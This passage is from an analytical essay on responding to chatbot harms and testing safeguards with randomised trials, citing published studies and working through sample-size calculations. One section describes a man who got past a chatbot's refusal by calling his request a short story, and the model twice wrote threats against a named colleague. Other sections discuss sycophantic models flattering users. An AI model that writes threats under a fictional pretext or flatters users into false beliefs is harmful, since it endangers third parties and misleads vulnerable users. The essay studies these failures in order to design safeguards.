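Different facts could call for a different response. If the old version sometimes explained suicide methods, restoring it would be wrong, and a cap on long conversations might be the best stopgap. If the flattery appeared with only one persona, the company could withdraw that persona. If a user was about to put her savings into a plan the chatbot had praised, she would need a correction before the rollback was complete.

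### A user who wants to threaten someone

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him frighten a former colleague, whom he names. The chatbot refuses. Over the next two weeks he opens new chats, says the request is for a short story, and asks about her route to work. Twice the chatbot writes a threat he could use.

The named target and repeated attempts justify an immediate human review. If the reviewer finds an imminent and credible risk, the company should notify the police, as OpenAI says it does. Otherwise it should suspend all his accounts while it investigates.

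Engineers then find that the model refuses 48 of 50 similar requests. They should fix the weakness the short-story disguise revealed, but the colleague can't depend on that fix. With a 4% failure rate, a man who made 20 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

The suspension might last 14 days and become permanent if a reviewer confirms the threats. On appeal, a second reviewer should consider whether the user is a novelist who carelessly used a real name. The company shouldn't reveal whether the colleague has complained. She needs a way to report him and someone to follow up, which Jane Doe says she didn't get.

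The company restores the old model in one case and suspends the user in the other because the causes differ. One change to the model made it flatter thousands of people, and undoing that change helps all of them. The model wrote the threats because one man kept pressing it, and no update will make him stop trying. But if the model wrote threats for most people who asked, the company would have to block those replies for everyone as well as suspend him. If the chatbot had convinced him that his colleague was plotting against him, he might be ill, and a ban without any offer of help might not end the delusion or the danger.

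### Releasing a measure at random

A company can test whether a measure works by applying it to a random group of users and comparing them with users who don't have it yet. Because the groups are random, other differences between them should roughly even out. A staged release can do this in steps, for example with 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and the company can stop at each step.

The early groups must also be chosen at random. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it might let users opt in to test new models before release. Volunteers can report problems, but they may differ from other users. Comparing the same people before and after a change also gives weak evidence. *Safety Nudges* (2026) showed people warnings about chatbot risks but did not attribute changes in their behaviour to the warnings, because their tasks might have changed or they might have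 become more alert to the risks.

Scoring replies is quick, but the test should also measure what happens to people, such as whether they sleep, see friends, get help or grow more certain of a false belief. Clicks on a helpline link are a poor substitute for measuring these outcomes. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) describes a test of warnings for people searching for child sexual abuse material on the dark web. The messages were shown on randomly assigned days, and every redesigned message drew more clicks to sources of help than a neutral one. But the rate of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change after the new messages appeared.

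A conversation meant to change someone's behaviour can also fail. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) randomly assigned people who had posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot or not. It found no significant difference between the two groups in how toxic their later comments were or how often moderators acted against them.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the four-week trial that led OpenAI's researchers to suggest break reminders. They randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) and three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). They asked participants to chat for at least five minutes a day and measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence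 on the chatbot and problematic use.

The trial measured its participants rather than the chatbot's replies, and random assignment made the nine groups comparable. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the team also registered its questions in advance and obtained ethics approval.

But its best-known finding, that the heaviest users fared worst, does not come from the random assignment, because participants chose how long to chat. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out holidays or the season as the reason. They also found that voice users were a little less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent chatting. This result is uncertain because people chatted longer in the voice versions, so the adjustment partly undoes the fair comparison that random assignment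 provided.

The trial also provides little evidence about extreme cases. Its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, researchers should expect fewer than one such person among the trial's 981 participants.

### Newer trials

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or using no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels,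 and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that tested a flattering update only by asking which version people preferred would probably keep it.

Short tests can also mislead by missing changes that emerge over weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to a model that researchers had steered to seek or avoid a relationship. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment had grown. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Four weeks with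 a relationship-seeking model brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the strictest limit on use by paying 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after the break ended. General wellbeing did not change significantly.

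This is good evidence that a user-side measure can affect people's lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, which may have influenced their answers. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result may not apply to people who rely on a companion chatbot.

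The comparison group's activity also matters. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to Replika while the comparison group played word games. Both groups had a daily task, so any difference between them was less likely to come from the routine itself.

### Half a million users in each group

Rare harms require much larger trials. Suppose a company wants to know whether a measure reduces the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by 20%, from 0.07% to 0.056%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% *power*. The number of users needed in each group is about

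n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.0007 and p₂ is 0.00056. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation is:

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.00126 ÷ 0.00014² ≈ 504,000

At that size, about 353 people in the comparison group would show signs, against 282 in the group with the measure. The difference is 71 people, and chance alone typically shifts it by about 25. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 2.1 million users per group, and detecting a 50% fall 67,000.

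These figures hold only if the company identifies every affected person correctly. If it used a classifier with the 95% detection rate and 1% false-flag rate assumed earlier, each group would need about 9.5 million users.

OpenAI has enough users for such a test, but a small companion app doesn't. Its developer could instead study a more common problem, such as severe loneliness. If 5% of the app's users were severely lonely, detecting a fall to 4% would take about 6,700 people per group. But a measure that reduces loneliness may not reduce delusions.

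### Following people who leave

A measure can look successful because the people it failed have left. Suppose 100 users are in crisis, and a strict new filter drives 40 of them to another service. The company will see 40% fewer people in crisis in its logs, even if nobody is better off. When it compares users who have the filter with users who don't, it should therefore keep everyone in their original group, including those who leave, and survey both groups later.

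Many people won't answer a follow-up survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, of whom 108 no longer used chatbots. If the people doing worst are the least likely to reply, the survey will make the measure being tested look more effective than it is.

The company should also look for new accounts and for false ages, which *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes as easy to use on Character.AI. Users who move to other services are harder to track. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but they had to rely on participants to report using other chatbots on their phones. Such reports may be unreliable. Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day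 group did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

A company's logs may not show that someone has stopped seeking help. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a person in crisis complained that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. They didn't call, and went to sleep. The company might count this as a successful referral. People also react differently to being told to get help. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), one person later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send them for help, while another felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor. A follow-up survey should ask whether people reached anyone, and whether they would tell a chatbot about such feelings again.

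### Withholding a protection

A randomised test leaves some people without a measure that might have helped them. This is easiest to defend when informed people disagree about whether the measure works. A forced break could calm one user and isolate another, so giving it to everyone without a test isn't clearly safer. Withholding a measure is much harder to defend when staff have good reason to believe it would prevent a serious injury, so a company should not randomise whether it acts against the man threatening his colleague.

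If the company expects a measure to help, it can release it to almost everyone and withhold it from a small random group. A group of about 280,000 people, compared with millions of other users, would be enough to detect the 20% fall. If the measure works, withholding it would mean that about 39 more people in that group show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Among the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, the measure would prevent such signs in about 126,000. If the measure might do harm, the company should instead start by giving it to a small group.

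Both groups should keep basic protections such as crisis referrals. Independent reviewers should be able to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. The rules for stopping should be set in advance, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely.

Consent is harder to obtain in a company's test than in an academic one. The researchers who steered a model to seek relationships had ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants throughout. A company can't easily get informed consent from a million users, and the people who most need protection may be the least likely to agree. It could at least announce that it tests safeguards this way, ask permission before surveying people or linking their records, and give everyone the safeguard once the evidence supports it.

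### What users propose

Users have their own ideas about which measures to try. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, searched ChatGPT's main Reddit forum for words related to sycophancy and analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users' concerns included delusions, addiction, unsupervised psychological support and ChatGPT blaming them for its own mistakes. One person who kept correcting ChatGPT's errors said it had repeatedly sent them links to a crisis line.

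Users proposed many remedies that people can try themselves. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT less flattering. Some users suggested starting a new chat or asking a second chatbot. One had given relatives access to several chatbots and watched them paste answers from one into another. For people already in trouble, users recommended patience and shared use over criticism, and some wanted ChatGPT to supplement a therapist rather than replace one.

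Users also wanted companies and governments to act, and proposed usage caps, age checks, separate modes for adults and minors, parental controls and automatic crisis detection. These proposals would both restrict people and change the model. Noshin and Sultana did not test any of them. The proposals also came from Reddit users, who tend to be younger and more technically skilled than the public. The researchers warn that the people most at risk may be the least likely to protect themselves, since someone who believes the chatbot's praise has little reason to write an instruction against it.

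A user suggested that ChatGPT should openly say that its default style is agreeable and offer alternatives. A company could test this fairly easily by trying it with a random group of users and following them for several months, though the preferences Ibrahim and colleagues found suggest that many people would keep the flattering style.
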